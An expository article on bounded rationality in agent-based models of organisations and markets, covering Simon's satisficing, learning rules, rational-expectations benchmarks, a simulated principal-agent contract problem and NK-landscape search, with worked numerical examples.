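# Bounded rationality, learning and search in agent-based models of organisations and markets

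## What a boundedly rational agent is and how a simulation uses one

A boundedly rational agent makes decisions with incomplete knowledge of its options and their results, and with limited ability to work them out. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and their interactions produce the collective outcome. An agent may stand for a person, a household or a whole firm. Researchers on organisations build these models to study how firms find better products and practices, and economists build them to study how prices form, how firms grow and why markets crash. In *Why Agents?*, Axtell (2000) reported that essentially every agent-based model that had appeared by then used some form of boundedly rational agent, and that dissatisfaction with perfectly rational agents was a very common reason for building such a model.

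### Full and bounded rationality

The idea of bounded rationality goes back to Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and to his study in 1934 and 1935 of public recreation in Milwaukee. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims, but they continually disagreed over how much money should go to maintaining the grounds and how much to supervising play. According to economic theory, they should have moved money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same return in both. They couldn't do this because they had no measure of what a dollar produced in either use, and they also had different ideas of what a playground was. One pictured a green oasis in a crowded city, and the other pictured a place where children could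 play with adult help.

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out what the classical model of choice requires. The decision maker must know every option, know or be able to compute what will follow from each, be certain how to value those results now and later, and be able to put very different kinds of results on one consistent scale of utility. The model allows for chance, as long as the decision maker knows the odds. *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Organizations* (Puranam, Stieglitz and colleagues, 2015) quotes Simon's name for this, "full or global rationality".

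Simon's boundedly rational decision maker has to search for options. They foresee the consequences poorly, partly because the world is uncertain and partly because working them out takes more computation than anyone can do. They also have no single scale on which to compare everything. Instead of maximising, they search and accept the first option that meets their aspiration level, which is the performance they regard as good enough.

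*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955), which first formalised bounded rationality, starts from the rule for a fully rational agent. Let A be the set of options that exist, V(s) the value of an outcome s, and P_a(s) the probability that option a leads to s. A fully rational agent picks the a in A that maximises the sum of P_a(s) × V(s) over all outcomes. Simon then relaxes this rule in three ways. The agent chooses from the options it has thought of, which may be a small part of A. The value of an outcome may take only two levels, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. And the agent needs to know only enough about which options lead to which outcomes to find one option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

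This procedure can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he reduced the number to examine to fewer than 100 in each case.

Simon's other example was a person selling a house, who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon also worked out the optimal acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day and setting the best prices from then on. To calculate it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the distribution of offers in every later period. A seller without that information starts with a high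 acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in.

A boundedly rational agent is one that falls short of full rationality. It can do so in many ways, and economists and organisation researchers use the term differently. Puranam and colleagues observe that economists typically assume agents still optimise, but add search costs, unstable preferences or processing errors. Organisation researchers more often mean an agent that looks for better options by reacting to feedback, which Puranam and colleagues call adaptive rationality. Most agents in simulations of organisations are adaptive in this sense.

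### The four parts of an agent

Puranam and colleagues describe any boundedly rational agent by four parts. The same scheme fits rational agents, so one can compare two models and see exactly where they differ.

| Part | What it is | In a rational-choice model |
|---|---|---|
| Task environment | The true set of possible actions and the results each would bring | The same |
| Representation | What the agent believes about the task environment | Identical to the task environment, or a correct probability distribution over it |
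| Choice process | How the agent picks an action, given those beliefs | Maximise expected utility |
| Transformation | How feedback changes the beliefs, and sometimes the choice process | No error to correct |

The most important gap is between the first two rows. Puranam and colleagues treat a model as one of bounded rationality when the agent's representation is incomplete or wrong. The choice process may also depart from maximising, but it need not. A manager who always picks the option that looks best is still boundedly rational if her representation of the options is wrong. A task environment can also contain other agents, whose behaviour changes it for everyone.

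Suppose a manager buys parts from one of two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time with probability 0.75 and supplier B with probability 0.5. An on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one 0. These probabilities and values are the task environment, which the manager does not know. The figures come from an example about restaurants by Puranam and colleagues. A simulation takes the manager through the following cycle.

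1. The manager starts with a representation. Two of four past orders from A arrived on time and four of six from B, so the manager believes that A is worth 0.5 and B 0.66. The true ranking is the other way round.
2. The manager chooses. One who maximises takes B. Many modellers instead let the agent sometimes try the option it thinks worse, with a frequency that depends on a parameter for choice noise, written τ. A common formula gives the probability of choosing B as e^(0.66/τ) divided by the sum of e^(0.5/τ) and e^(0.66/τ). With τ = 0.1 that is 0.83, and with τ = 1 it is 0.54, close to a coin toss. (Puranam and colleagues print 0.75 and 0.52, which do not follow from their formula.)
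3. Feedback arrives. Suppose the manager ordered from B and the parts came late: a result of 0.
4. The manager revises the belief by some fraction of the surprise. That fraction is the learning rate. At 0.1, the belief in B falls from 0.66 to 0.66 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.66) = 0.594. At 0.9 it collapses to 0.066.
5. The cycle starts again with the new belief.

The modeller's choices strongly affect the manager's behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, a maximising manager stays with B after the late delivery, because the belief in B is 0.594 and the belief in A is only 0.5. The manager tries A only after three late deliveries in a row, which lower the belief in B to 0.594, 0.535 and then 0.481. With a learning rate of 0.9, the manager switches at once, but a single late delivery from A would then cut the belief in A to 0.05, and the manager would return to B, the worse supplier. While the manager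 buys from B, the belief in A does not change, because the manager gets no new evidence about A.

### From one agent to a simulation

Suppose a simulation has 1,000 of these managers, all with the same starting beliefs, choice noise of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. On average, 832 of them order from B in the first period and 168 from A. Half of B's customers receive their parts on time and raise their belief in B to 0.694, while the other half lower it to 0.594. Of A's customers, 126 raise their belief in A to 0.55 and 42 lower it to 0.45. The managers started out identical but now hold four different sets of beliefs, although the programmer wrote in no differences between them. When they choose again, about 795 order from B, which begins a slow drift towards A, the better supplier, that the programmer did not write in either.

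One could do the calculations so far on paper because the managers do not affect one another. Now suppose A can serve only 300 customers and delivers late to the rest. Each manager's results then depend on what the others choose, since a rush to A worsens its delivery record, and the calculation soon becomes too complicated to do on paper. Researchers use agent-based models for problems like this. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, define the method as a way to represent the behaviour of individuals to study social phenomena. In most such models, each agent is a software object with its own data and rules, and nobody specifies the aggregate outcome in advance. The rules can be as general as "seek greater utility" or as specific as cutting prices by 5% when inventory exceeds its target.

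Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, describes three steps for building an agent-based model. The modeller chooses the agents and gives each a method of deciding, reproduces the relevant institutions and market mechanisms in software, and lets the agents interact over time. Farmer's example of a decision rule is a later version of Simon's house seller. The owner looks up recent sales of comparable houses and asks about 5% more. If the house has not sold after a month or so, the owner cuts the price by about 10%, and keeps cutting it until somebody buys or the owner gives up. This rule is easier to write as a few lines of if-else code than as an equation.

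Tesfatsion (2022), in *Agent-Based Computational Economics*, compares running a simulation to growing cultures in a dish, because the researcher sets the initial states and then only observes. In each period the agents gather information and decide, and the computer works out the consequences. Agents may decide all at once or one after another, and this choice can distort the results. If the thousand managers always chose in the same order and supplier A had room for 300, the managers at the top of the list would get first choice of the better supplier in every period. The output would then show a lasting group of seemingly well-run firms that owed their success to their place in the list. Axtell's remedy is to shuffle the order every period.

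### What one run proves

A run of the program shows that its starting states and rules are enough to produce its outcome. Axtell, borrowing a term from Simon and Allen Newell, calls each run a sufficiency theorem of the form "R if A", where A is the model and R is the result. Axtell and Farmer write it as S′ = B(S, N), where agents that start in states S and follow behaviours B end up in states S′ after N interactions. The word "theorem" is right even for a model with many chance events, because the computer draws its random numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed value, so the same seed and starting states always give the same result.

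The theorem is narrow, however, because one run doesn't show whether R would still hold with a slightly different learning rate or another seed. A mathematician can often settle such a question by differentiating a formula, but a simulator has to rerun the model many times with different settings. Testing ten values for each of five parameters means 100,000 combinations, and running each combination with a hundred seeds takes ten million runs.

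Sufficiency also does not show that the rules are the ones people actually follow. An example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, probably the best-known agent-based model in economics. Axtell and Farmer run a version with equal numbers of red and blue households on a 50-by-50 grid. A household moves unless at least three of its eight neighbours share its colour. High levels of segregation emerge though no household wants them. The model's discovery is that mild preferences can produce segregation, but it does not show that they did so in any particular city.

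Epstein (2006) writes in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." But Epstein treats rules that grow the pattern as only a candidate explanation. For example, a well-known mathematical procedure draws a convincing spleenwort fern by putting down the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. When several sets of rules produce the same pattern equally well, the modeller has to choose between them using evidence about the agents themselves, perhaps from a psychology laboratory. This problem has grown as the tools have improved. *Inverse Generative Social Science* describes methods that start from the collective pattern and evolve whole families of agents that can generate it.

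### Why simulations favour simple agents

Agent-based modelling doesn't require agents to be simple. Tesfatsion insists that their decision methods can range from plain behavioural rules to sophisticated learning algorithms that plan ahead. Most agents are simple, though, partly for a practical reason.

Simon pointed out that assuming perfect rationality allows economists to predict behaviour "without stirring out of our armchairs", since the environment and that assumption together determine what people will do. In a simulation, however, the program has to do the optimising. The manager's learning rule takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per order. A manager who looked for the best possible plan for 20 orders by listing every sequence of choices and deliveries would face 4²⁰ sequences, about a trillion. John Gittins and David Jones proved in 1974 that an optimal degree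 of experimenting exists for problems like this one, but Puranam and colleagues note that applying it takes too much information and computation except under very particular assumptions. Optimising is harder still when agents must also forecast one another. Under rational expectations, the assumption that agents' forecasts are right on average given the model they live in, the modeller has to solve for all periods at once, as Tesfatsion explains, while a simulation moves forward one period at a time.

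Axtell and Farmer observe that assuming rationality makes equations easier to work with and simulations harder. They acknowledge that agent-based modellers therefore choose simple rules for convenience as well as realism. A modeller who criticises economists for assuming maximisation because it is easy to solve is open to the same criticism for choosing a rule because it runs fast. Limited computing ability does give people some reason to use simple rules too. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) calls it a natural conjecture that households and firms in complex, uncertain settings rely on heuristics and simplified models. But the conjecture does not establish which of the many possible heuristics they use. Axtell and Farmer recall the economist Thomas Sargent's warning about getting lost in the "wilderness of bounded rationality".

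A modeller first works out the rational benchmark, which is the outcome that fully rational agents would reach in the same environment. For the managers, with no limit on supplier A's capacity, it is 75 on-time deliveries in every 100 orders. Without this benchmark, nobody can tell whether a poor result is due to the managers or the suppliers. The modeller then chooses a decision rule, here a learning rule with some noise in the choice. Next, the modeller measures what can be observed, such as how much one late delivery affects real purchasing managers, and estimates the rest by finding the learning rate and noise at which the simulated suppliers' market shares match the recorded ones. Finally, the modeller tests the model on evidence that was not used in the earlier steps, because a model with an adjustable learning rate, noise and starting beliefs can fit many histories that never happened.

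## Choosing the rational benchmark

When supplier A can serve everyone, the managers have an obvious benchmark of 75 on-time deliveries in every 100 orders. The benchmark is less obvious once A can serve only 300 of the 1,000 managers and is late to the rest, while B has no limit. The best split sends 300 managers to A and 700 to B, and 225 + 350 = 575 parts arrive on time. Rational managers would not keep to this split, because those at B gain by moving to A as long as A's customers have a better chance of on-time delivery. They stop moving when 450 managers order from A, where the chance is then 225/450 = 0.5, the same as at B. Only 225 + 275 = 500 parts then arrive on time.

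In the first period of the earlier simulation, 168 managers ordered from A and 832 from B. With the limit on A, they would receive 126 + 416 = 542 parts on time, which is 33 fewer than the best possible number and 42 more than rational managers would get. Limited knowledge would therefore look harmful to a modeller who reported only the first comparison and helpful to one who reported only the second.

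### Four benchmarks

The figure of 575 is the best outcome under full information, which someone could achieve if they knew the whole task environment and could direct every agent. The agents' shortfall from it includes everything they lose through ignorance, poor reasoning or getting in one another's way. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of reasoning alone, because thinking harder does not give a manager facts she has never seen.

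The best decision given the agent's information is a fairer benchmark for its reasoning. Eusepi and Preston (2023) follow the philosopher John Rawls in defining a person's rationality by "how well he reasons from whatever information he has, however incomplete". A manager whose past orders favour B, and who has one order left to place, should choose B even though A is the better supplier. With many orders left, she would need to experiment to the optimal degree, which can seldom be computed. The modeller must also decide what the manager believed before her first order.

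When agents' choices affect one another's results, a rational agent has to forecast what the others will do. The split of 450 and 550 is a rational-expectations equilibrium, because every manager correctly expects half her parts to arrive on time and none can do better by switching. The economist John Muth introduced the idea in 1961 with a market in which firms choose their output one period before they sell it. In his model, prices and quantities are measured as differences from their long-run averages. Demand is −βp, where p is the price, and supply is γpᵉ + u, where pᵉ is the price that firms expected and u is a chance effect such as a good harvest. Setting demand equal to supply gives p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β.

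Let β = 1 and γ = 1.5, and suppose firms expect u to be 2.5 this season. A firm that considers only the harvest will forecast a price of −2.5. But if every firm does so, they all cut output, and the price is on average 1.5 × 2.5 − 2.5 = +1.25. The only forecast that is right on average is −1, since 1.5 × 1 − 2.5 = −1. Finding this forecast takes one line of algebra here, but it can be impossible in a larger model.

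When none of these three is available, a modeller can use the best policy an optimising algorithm can find by numerical search or by training, as when simulated firms are trained to maximise profit. Comparing a simple rule with this policy can show that the rule misses achievable gains, but not how far either falls short of the true optimum.

| Benchmark | Question it answers fairly | When the modeller can't compute it |
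|---|---|---|
| Best outcome under full information | How much do the agents lose in total? | The options are too many to check: 50 yes-or-no choices allow about 10¹⁵ combinations |
| Best decision given the agent's information | How well do the agents reason? | Each trial changes what later choices are worth, except in special cases |
| Rational-expectations equilibrium | Where would agents end up who forecast one another correctly? | Forecasts depend on the circumstances of very many different agents |
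| Best policy an algorithm can find | Does a simple rule leave attainable gains unused? | The modeller can usually compute one, but its distance from the optimum stays unknown |

### The case for rational agents

Some economists would use the equilibrium itself as the model and leave out boundedly rational agents. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave the best-known argument for doing so. An expert billiard player doesn't calculate angles from formulas, yet a theory that treats him as if he did will predict his shots well, because otherwise he wouldn't be an expert. In the same way, economists can treat firms as if they maximise returns, because a firm that strays far from doing so is unlikely to stay in business for long. Friedman argued that pointing out that managers do not calculate marginal costs is not a valid objection unless another theory, without that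 assumption, predicts better over as wide a range of cases.

Robert Lucas, who did much to bring rational expectations into macroeconomics, thought that people who revise sensible rules of thumb in the light of experience, in a reasonably stable environment, should come to behave approximately as the equilibrium predicts. Suppose, for example, that the price in Muth's market starts 2 above normal, no further shocks arrive, and firms forecast the average of all past prices. The next prices, relative to normal, are −3, 0.75 and 0.125, approaching the rational forecast of 0. *Learning to optimize* (2015) presents such convergence as the learning literature's answer to the charge that rational expectations are unrealistic. Lucas and Edward Prescott pointed out in 1971 that a firm with a fixed forecasting rule goes on making errors that are costly and easy to correct, so a modeller who gives agents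 such a rule has to explain why they never notice these errors.

Thomas Sargent's "wilderness" adds a practical objection to abandoning rational expectations, which fix every agent's forecasts without adding a free parameter. Once a modeller gives them up, Sargent writes, there is "an infinite number of ways to be wrong". Sargent did not conclude that economists should avoid adaptive agents. A chapter of his 1993 book, available online as QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies*, puts them into five environments that economists had already analysed under rational expectations, so that the effect of adaptation is visible.

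### Replies

The billiard player gets clear feedback on thousands of similar shots, but the manager who orders only from B gets no feedback about A, so her mistake can last as long as she stays in business. Competition does not remove the mistake if all her competitors make it too. The "as if" argument is therefore strong for repeated decisions with quick and complete feedback, and much weaker for decisions about a merger or a new product.

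Whether learning converges to equilibrium depends on the learning rule as well as the environment. If the firms in Muth's market forecast that the last price will repeat, prices run 2, −3, 4.5, −6.75 and so on, and never settle. Even where learning does lead to equilibrium, the argument from learning applies only to the end state, which agents may never reach if the environment keeps changing.

*The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, by the economist Benjamin Moll, goes further and argues that rational expectations have also lost their practical advantage in one large class of models. In a model with a single representative household, the wage depends on the stock of capital and the level of productivity, so the household can forecast the wage by forecasting those two numbers. In a model where households differ, the wage depends on how many households have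 each combination of income and wealth, which a computer may store as a list of 100,000 numbers. To forecast next year's list, a household would also have to know how all the others will save. In Moll's example, someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage would have to forecast the distribution of assets across the whole economy to forecast interest rates.

Economists have made progress in solving such models, but solving them still takes an enormous amount of computation. Moll finds it implausible that households solve problems that the best available methods cannot solve. A simulation needs little computation to update the distribution from period to period. The amount of computation grows enormously only when every agent has to forecast the distribution.

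Moll answers the wilderness objection with three requirements for any replacement. It must make the agents' problem easier to compute, agree with evidence on how people form expectations, and let beliefs respond to how prices behave in the model. The first requirement excludes several popular theories that define people's beliefs as a distorted version of the rational forecast, because someone would have to compute the rational forecast first. The three requirements rule out some alternatives but don't identify a single rule, and Moll calls the case for the alternatives speculative.

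Moll wants to keep optimising agents and prices that clear markets, and most agent-based models drop both, so Moll's criticism isn't a defence of those models in general. But it does suggest a benchmark for markets in which nobody can compute the full equilibrium. The modeller specifies what agents believe about future prices, lets them make the best decisions given those beliefs, and finds the prices at which markets clear now. Economists call this a temporary equilibrium. Algorithms may also help. In 2026, Moll and colleagues published a method that improves decision rules step by step in games with very many agents who see only part of what is going on.

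### The hidden-action problem and its standard solution

The hidden-action problem has a well-understood rational solution, so it is a good example of how modellers replace rational agents with boundedly rational ones. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent to do a task. She sees the outcome x but not the agent's effort a, and chance also affects the outcome, so she can't infer his effort. The agent dislikes effort and risk, while the principal is risk-neutral. She chooses a rule s(x) that sets how much of the outcome he receives.

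In Bengt Holmström's 1979 formulation, the principal chooses s(x) to maximise the expected value of x − s(x), subject to two constraints. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least as much utility as he could get elsewhere. The incentive-compatibility constraint requires that the effort the principal plans for be the effort the agent would choose under that contract.

For a principal who does not mind risk, the solution satisfies

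1/V′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a).

Here V′ is the agent's extra utility from a little more pay, f(x, a) is the probability density of outcome x when he makes effort a, and fₐ is the change in that density when he tries slightly harder. The ratio fₐ/f measures how strongly an outcome points to extra effort. The multiplier λ reflects how tightly the participation constraint binds, and μ does the same for the incentive constraint. If μ were 0, pay would be the same for every outcome, so the agent would carry no risk but would have no reason to work. The contract therefore makes him bear some risk by paying him more for outcomes that hard work makes more likely.

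Leitner and Wall (2021) simulated this problem in *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*. They set the outcome at x = 50a + θ, where θ is a normally distributed chance factor with a mean of 0, and the agent's utility at (1 − e^(−0.5s))/0.5 − 0.1a². They also restricted the principal to paying a fixed percentage of the outcome. Holmström's formula does not lead to a fixed percentage here, because its left side is e^(0.5s) with this utility function. Pay therefore rises with the logarithm of the right side, and each further gain in the outcome adds less to the agent's pay.

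One can find the best percentage by hand when the chance factor is held at 0. For each percentage, the agent picks the effort at which the extra pay from working slightly harder is worth exactly the extra trouble, and the principal compares the results.

| Agent's share of the outcome | Effort he chooses | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65 | 81.8 |
| 2% | 1.92 | 93.9 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 54.5 |

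The best share is almost exactly 2%. A larger share makes the agent work less, because he is soon paid enough that more money hardly matters to him. If the principal could see his effort and pay a fixed sum for it, and the agent had nothing to gain elsewhere, she would ask for an effort of 4.43 and keep about 213. An agent who reaches 95% of the optimum under a percentage contract therefore reaches only about 41% of the full-information optimum. In a calm environment, most of this gap comes from restricting the contract to a percentage. Chance barely affects the outcome there, so the principal can infer the agent's effort from it, and a bonus for reaching a target would work far better.

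### Limited principals and agents

Leitner and Wall limit what both parties know and let them deal with each other for 20 periods.

| | Standard model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the chance factor | Both know it | Neither knows it |
| Possible effort levels | Both know them all | The agent knows them all, the principal finds a few at a time |
| Agent's preferences and productivity | Both know them | Both know them |
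| Actual effort and actual chance factor | Only the agent knows them | Only the agent knows them |
| Contract | Any rule | A percentage of the outcome |
| Duration | One period | 20 periods |

In each period the simulation runs through these steps.

1. The principal has a target effort in mind, which is random at the start, and sets the percentage that she thinks best for it.
2. The agent forecasts the chance factor as the average of the values he remembers. He accepts the contract if it is good enough and chooses the effort that suits him best.
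3. Chance acts and both see the outcome. The agent sees the chance factor as well.
4. The principal estimates the chance factor by assuming that the agent made the target effort. If the target was 1.5, the actual effort 1.6 and the chance factor 3, the outcome is 83. She subtracts 75 and concludes that the chance factor was 8.
5. She looks at two other effort levels, drawn either from near her target or from farther away, and keeps whichever of the three promises her most.

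Leitner and Wall want the principal to search farther afield after bad luck, but the condition they print has her do so after good luck. Anyone who rebuilds the model should check this rule for choosing between a near and a far search.

They ran 108 combinations of settings 700 times each. The next table gives the average effort in period 20 as a fraction of the optimal effort under a percentage contract. In the runs shown, near and far searches were equally likely, and a near search covered a fifth of the possible efforts. The columns differ in the standard deviation of the chance factor, given as a percentage of the optimal outcome.

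| Past periods that both remember | 5% | 25% | 45% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The figure ranges from 0.65 to 0.97 across all 108 combinations. Memory matters most, but even a principal who forgets nothing falls slightly short of the optimum. Leitner and Wall attribute the shortfall to what they call the Sisyphus effect. The principal raises her target until it is close to the highest effort she thinks she can get from the agent. That limit changes whenever her forecast of the chance factor changes. If it drops below her target, she knows only that the target has become impossible, so she starts again from a random effort level. The closer she is to the optimum, the more easily a small forecast error sends her back.

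The average of 0.71 also includes periods in which the agent exceeded the optimal effort. In the most turbulent setting with a memory of one period, he did so about a fifth of the time, by some 30% on average. These periods offset shortfalls in the average, so an agent who makes 0.7 of the optimal effort in one period and 1.3 in the next averages 1. A modeller should therefore also report the average absolute deviation from the optimal effort, or what each party earned.

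Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), in *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, reported what each party earned in a similar model. In every scenario, the principal's utility stayed close to what the standard contract would give her, while the agent lost between about 20% and 60% of his. When the principal remembers little or the environment is turbulent, she offers the agent a smaller percentage, and he bears nearly all of the loss caused by her limited knowledge.

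### Changing one assumption at a time

Researchers call this kind of conversion agentization, and Reinwald and colleagues describe it as relaxing a model's assumptions step by step. Separate steps are useful because the combined effect of two limitations is seldom the sum of their individual effects. Suppose again that the managers face no limit on supplier A. If they know the true delivery rates but choose with noise of 0.1, they receive 73.1 parts on time in every 100 orders, a loss of 1.9 against the benchmark of 75. If they choose without noise but hold their mistaken starting beliefs, they all order from B and receive 50, a loss of 25. With both limitations they receive 54.2. Noise slightly hurts managers whose beliefs are correct, but it helps those with mistaken beliefs because it sends some of them to A by accident. A modeller who introduced both changes at once would see a loss of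 20.8 and could not tell what caused it.

Leitner and Wall gave the principal and the agent the same memory in every run, so one cannot tell from their results whose memory matters. Reinwald and colleagues varied the two separately. A longer memory for the principal significantly raised the agent's utility, while a longer memory for the agent made no significant difference. They set out to limit only what the parties know about the environment, but their principal also has to discover possible effort levels two at a time, so their comparison with the standard contract does not fully isolate the effect of limited knowledge. A run in which the principal knew the environment fully but still searched this way would separate the two effects.

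The benchmark must also assume the same environment that the managers face. When A has room for only 300 customers, that limit alone lowers the best possible result from the old benchmark of 75 on-time parts per 100 orders to 57.5. The managers achieve 54.2, so the limit accounts for 17.5 of the 20.8 parts by which they fall short of the old benchmark.

A sound procedure is to first simulate fully rational agents and check that they reproduce the known solution, which catches programming errors and accidental changes to the environment. The modeller then relaxes each assumption on its own before relaxing them in combination. This takes more runs, but it shows more clearly what drives the results. Wall and Leitner (2020), in *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research*, count the loss of that clarity as a drawback of agent-based modelling.

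The modeller should record performance throughout the run as well as at the end. In Leitner and Wall's calm environment with a memory of one period, principals whose near search covers a third of the possible efforts reach 0.83 of the optimum after 20 periods, and those whose near search covers a fifth reach 0.82. But the first group comes within 0.2 of the optimum after about 8 periods, and the second after about 16.

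Differences in speed can even reverse a ranking, depending on when a study stops. *Decision-facilitating information in hidden-action setups* (Leitner and Wall, 2019) compares calm and turbulent environments when both parties remember one period and a near search covers a tenth of the possible efforts. In the turbulent environment, effort rose to around 0.7 of the optimum within two periods and stayed there. In the calm one, it rose more slowly and reached about 0.74 by the twentieth period. It overtook effort in the turbulent environment only after about ten periods, so a study that stopped at period five would have ranked the turbulent environment first.

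## Search rules: how simulated organisations look for better options

Leitner and Wall's principal looks for a better target along a single line, from low effort to high. Most firms have to search among combinations of choices, where a change that looks good by itself may not fit the firm's other choices. Organisation researchers often simulate such firms with the NK model, in which N is the number of choices a firm makes and K is the number of other choices that affect the value of each one. The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the model to study evolution. *The evolution of Wright's (1932) adaptive field to contemporary interpretations and uses* (Gerrits and Marks, 2014) traces the underlying picture, a landscape with peaks and valleys, to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Wall and Leitner credit Daniel Levinthal with bringing the model into management research in 1997, and by 2019 the field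 had produced more than 70 studies based on it.

### How the NK model works

A performance landscape assigns a performance value to every combination of choices. In the NK model, each choice is yes or no, written 1 or 0, so N choices allow 2ᴺ combinations. Chang and Harrington (2006), in *Agent-Based Models of Organizations*, describe the standard three-step construction of the landscape.

1. For each choice, the modeller selects the K other choices that influence its contribution to performance. Kauffman selected them at random, while organisation researchers often set the pattern themselves.
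2. For every setting of that choice and its K influences, the modeller draws a contribution between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. This takes 2ᴷ⁺¹ draws per choice.
3. The performance of a combination is the average of its N contributions: v(x) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)/N.

A landscape with N = 10 and K = 5 therefore takes 640 random numbers, which fix the performance of 1,024 combinations.

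This example, with N = 3 and K = 1, is small enough to work out by hand. A furniture maker chooses where to sell, what to sell and when to produce it. In the last four columns, the first digit is the choice itself and the second is the choice that influences it.

| Choice | 0 means | 1 means | Influenced by | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Channel | Shops | Online | Choice 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
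| 2. Product | Standard sizes | Made to measure | Choice 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3. Production | For stock | On demand | Choice 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Selling online contributes 0.9 if the furniture is made to measure and 0.2 if it comes in standard sizes. The firm that sells standard sizes through shops and produces for stock is combination 000. Its contributions are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so its performance is 0.6.

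### Local search and where it gets stuck

A firm that searches locally tries changing one choice at a time and keeps any change that improves its performance. The next table shows the performance of each of the eight combinations, the single changes that would improve it, and the chance that a firm starting there ends at 111. These chances assume that the firm is equally likely to take any of the improving steps available.

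| Combination | Contributions | Performance | Improving steps | Chance of ending at 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.600 | None | 0 |
| 001 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.300 | 000, 011, 101 | 7/12 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.400 | 000, 110 | 1/2 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.400 | 111 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.400 | 000, 110 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.367 | 100, 111 | 3/4 |
| 110 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.533 | 111 | 1 |
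| 111 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.800 | None | 1 |

Two combinations are peaks, meaning that no single step from them improves performance. The best is 111, at 0.8, and the other is 000, at 0.6. A firm at 000 would do worse if it made just one change, whether going online, offering made-to-measure furniture or producing on demand. It would gain only by making all three.

The last column is calculated from the one before it. For example, a firm at 101 moves to 111 half the time and to 100 half the time. From 100 it has an even chance of ending at 111, so its overall chance from 101 is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. With a random start, all eight combinations are equally likely, so the chance that local search reaches the better peak is the average of the last column, 2/3. Average final performance is therefore 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.733, compared with the full-information benchmark of 0.8.

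A programmer who codes this example may get a chance of 0.6875 instead of 0.667 because of rounding. Combinations 010 and 011 both perform at exactly 0.4, so neither improves on the other. But in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1 comes out about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ higher than 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5, so the simulated firm at 010 treats 011 as an improvement and sometimes moves there. Requiring every improvement to exceed a tiny threshold removes the error.

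How often firms get stuck depends mainly on K. With K = 0, each choice has one better setting whatever the others are, so there is one peak and every firm reaches it. With K = N − 1, changing any choice redraws all N contributions, so a firm cannot predict a combination's performance from that of its neighbours. *A General Theory of Adaptive Walks* (Kauffman and Levin, 1987) uses this uncorrelated landscape as its baseline case. Each combination has N neighbours, and each of these N + 1 combinations is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that a given combination is a peak is 1/(N + 1). The expected number of peaks is therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1), which is about 93 for 10 choices and almost 50,000 for 20. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) note more generally that local adaptation and selection drive agents to the closest peak, which may be very far from the best.

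### Levinthal's results

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal (1997) modelled a population of organisations, each a single agent with its own combination of attributes. The organisations adapted by local search, and selection removed some of them according to their performance. Levinthal wanted to know how much of the change in a population comes from organisations that adapt and how much from organisations that fail and are replaced.

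An organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect on its later form whenever the landscape had several peaks, because the starting point determined which peak the organisation found. In the furniture example, a third of the firms end up selling standard sizes through shops and two thirds sell made-to-measure furniture online. All the firms face the same customers and follow the same rule, but an observer might wrongly attribute the split to differences in talent or markets.

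Local search can be supplemented by long jumps, in which a firm tries a distant combination instead of a neighbouring one. According to *Toward a fitness landscape model of firms' IT-enabled dynamic capabilities*, a 2019 study that uses Levinthal's local search rule, long jumps make poor use of past experience and are therefore likely to lower performance. The risk depends on whether the firm can test a combination before adopting it. The seven combinations other than 000 average 0.457, so a firm that jumps from 000 without testing usually ends up worse off. A firm that can test first loses only the resources used in the test. Long jumps are most useful to firms that are performing badly, because the chance of finding something better falls as performance improves. With N = 10, a random combination beats a performance of 0.5 half the time, but it beats 0.7 only 1.3% of the time.

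In the most cited part of the paper, tightly coupled organisations (those with high K) failed at high rates when the environment changed. Those that reoriented successfully were much more likely to survive. Loosely coupled organisations could adapt one choice at a time, so their survival was not linked to reorientation.

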